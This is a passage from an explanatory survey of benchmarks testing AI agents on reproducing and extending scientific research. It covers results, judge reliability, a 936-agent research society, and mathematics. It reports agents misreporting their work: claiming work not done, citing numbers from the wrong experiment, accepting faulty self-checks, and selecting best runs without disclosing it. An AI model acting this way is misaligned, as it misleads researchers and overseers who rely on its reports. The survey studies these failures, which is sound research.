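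Falck and colleagues then tested Faraday on 68 tasks from fields outside its training, such as materials science and weather forecasting. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of them, compared with 73% of the tasks it had trained on. On the new tasks, it beat Claude by an average of 6% and GPT-5.5 by 8%. Better instructions don't seem to replace the training, since 24 rounds of automatic prompt rewriting barely helped GPT-5.5. Faraday's training therefore carried over to new subjects, but the new tasks still involved recreating a figure.

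The size of the gain depends on a judge that agrees only loosely with experts. Falck and colleagues picked ten tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed most, then had 19 people with research training in the field rank six attempts per task on several of them. The rank correlation between the rubric judge and the experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts. If there were no ties, the rubric judge and an expert would put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two experts. When the two judges ordered a pair differently, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance. Agreement would probably be higher on less disputed tasks.

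In a second study, experts looked only at cases where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead. They ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons with the two other systems, about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the judge's rankings in those cases, but it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday's work on average. Faraday had also trained for hundreds of steps on scores from this kind of judge, and the other systems had not.

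None of this tested original research. The closest was a set of 20 "imagined" tasks, which Claude Opus 4.8 created by altering ten papers so that a figure used different data or made a different claim. These tasks have no published answer, but the agent still received the question and much of the method. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, though Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on imagined tasks.

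Training on many more papers would also bring back the problem of irreproducible results. Falck and colleagues think they have mostly avoided it so far by choosing highly regarded papers. In a larger set, some published figures would be wrong, and a judge that rewarded matching them would train the model to produce wrong figures. The researchers say they would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that report it honestly.

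### Fifteen open research problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested original research more directly in *Into the Unknown*. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and described what a successful one would have to achieve. One of the 15 problems is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems, including this one, are exploratory, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

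Each agent had internet access and no time limit, and could return to its work up to five times. It received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's direction and the full list of conditions, so it didn't need to rebuild the earlier work or think of a research question. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents carry out an idea, not how well they choose one.

Every submission had to pass three gates by meeting every item in each. The integrity gate covered honesty, for example whether the numbers in the paper came from the recorded experiments. The completeness gate covered the required files and records, and the sufficiency gate covered the scientist's conditions for success.

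None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed all three. Twenty-one passed the integrity gate, only one of those was also complete, and none met every condition for success. The table also shows results under a looser standard, which requires meeting 90% of the success conditions.

| Agent | Passed the integrity gate | Integrity items met | Other items met | Met at least 90% of success conditions |
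|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |

The zero partly results from this all-or-nothing rule. Some conditions also cover record-keeping, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan dated before the final tests. Fifty-two submissions met the scientific targets, while 83 fell short.

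Many of the other failures were serious. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completeness check on the faulty schedule instead of the plan. The check showed all 41 scheduled runs as finished, and the agent missed the other four.

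Other failures are harder to interpret because nobody has completed these projects. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on three other materials. It reported these shortfalls and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues count that as giving up too early, and it may have been. But when an agent reproduces a verified paper, the evaluator knows that someone has already obtained the result. In these projects, a target could be impossible to reach, and an agent that correctly reported that would still fail. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell how many of the 15 problems a good researcher would solve under the same rules.

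The results are weak evidence that models that are better at reproduction are also better at original research. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Opus 5 both here and on PaperBenchX, but it is a newer model, and general ability could explain both results.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. To check its verdicts, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous follow-ups that three of the agents had written to the scientists' own papers. Lee and colleagues then split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and compared each with GPT-6 Astra's verdict.

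| What the scientist assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses, as a reviewer would see them | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is limited evidence, because no submission in the benchmark met every condition. The check therefore can't show whether the judge would recognise a fully successful paper. The last row shows what a rubric tends to miss. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it included the comparisons.

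The pass rate also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second judge from a different company regraded 30 of the submissions. It ranked the developers' agents in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had but passed twice as many submissions. The matching order makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the ranking, although 30 submissions is a small sample. If the same ratio held for the whole benchmark, about 42 submissions would have passed the integrity gate instead of 21.

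### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To check whether agents were inventing results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the claims without proper support gave a number that was in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Suppose an agent analysed the invented survey twice, getting 0.18 for all staff and 0.11 without part-timers. If its paper gave 0.11 as the result for all staff, the claim would be false even though the agent had computed that number.

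A reproduction test would usually catch this mistake, because 0.11 doesn't match the published 0.18. A new study has no published value to compare with, and searching the files for 0.11 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the number is there. In the labelled sample, a simple search like this accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. An agent can therefore look more reliable in a reproduction test than it would be in original work.

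Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to trace numbers by checking whether the words around each one identify the right source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a claim that fails this check isn't necessarily wrong.

They also describe two other tests of original research. In InnovationEval, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, but said little or nothing about having selected it. Correcting for this selection removed most of the claimed improvement. In the other test, agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. They handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. This is what we would expect if debugging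 skills carry over to original research but scientific judgment doesn't.

### A community of 936 agents

A larger experiment, published in November 2026, gave agents more freedom. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

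The agents reproduced every headline finding they tested when they recomputed it from saved output files, but their reviews were much less reliable when they only read the text. In text-only reviews, the agents caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. They also struggled to interpret results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. An agent can reproduce a paper perfectly without having to decide what a nonsignificant result shows.

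Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The size of the difference depends on the comparison. In one that Maier describes, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matching human preprints on a 10-point scale. The agent studies scored about 2 points higher for rigour and only 0.39 points lower for novelty. But their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Studies from the other 34 scored about the same as the human preprints.

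The other comparison covered continual learning, research on teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, and 76% proposed a solution that beat the best existing one. For the 125 agent studies, the figures were 20% and 11%. These gaps probably exaggerate the difference, because all the human papers had been accepted by major conferences, which favour new methods that work, and the agent studies had not been selected that way.

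The smaller gap is uncertain too, because the ratings came from language models. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers, and ratings from automated judges matched theirs only weakly. The scientists were themselves biased toward ideas that resembled their own. Even so, both comparisons suggest that the agents were better at careful checking than at finding something new to say.

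### Everyday research tasks

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

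None of the six newer models covered in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard for its employees in November. Two of them lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee work that a research group would accept from its own staff.

According to Hong and colleagues, the tasks also include planning research projects. A reproduction test leaves this out because the original researchers have already planned the study. But the 65% average also includes other work, such as graphic design, so it doesn't separately measure how well the models do research.

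### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, AI systems have produced major original results. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-open problems. Another AI-produced proof concerns the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has verified the proof, but no one yet understands it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians are working together to extract a version that people can read.

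These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat what people have already done. They are weaker evidence about whether reproduction skills carry over to original research, because a famous open problem, like a reproduction task, has a question someone else chose and a definite test of success, even though nobody knows its answer in advance.

That test makes a large difference when a system can try many times. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker will identify the correct proof. Now suppose the agent writes 5,000 empirical papers with the same success rate, and a judge accepts every good paper but also 1% of the bad ones. On average, the judge will accept five good papers and about 50 bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted papers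 will be good.

Much of the gap between mathematics and the other fields could therefore come from how easily a system can check its work, rather than how original the work must be. If so, reproduction scores should better predict how well a system does research where a program can verify the result, such as finding a faster algorithm, than research where people must judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

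Machine checking has limits even in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may differ from the theorem in the paper, so a person still has to compare the two. Torres describes a gap of this kind in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication.
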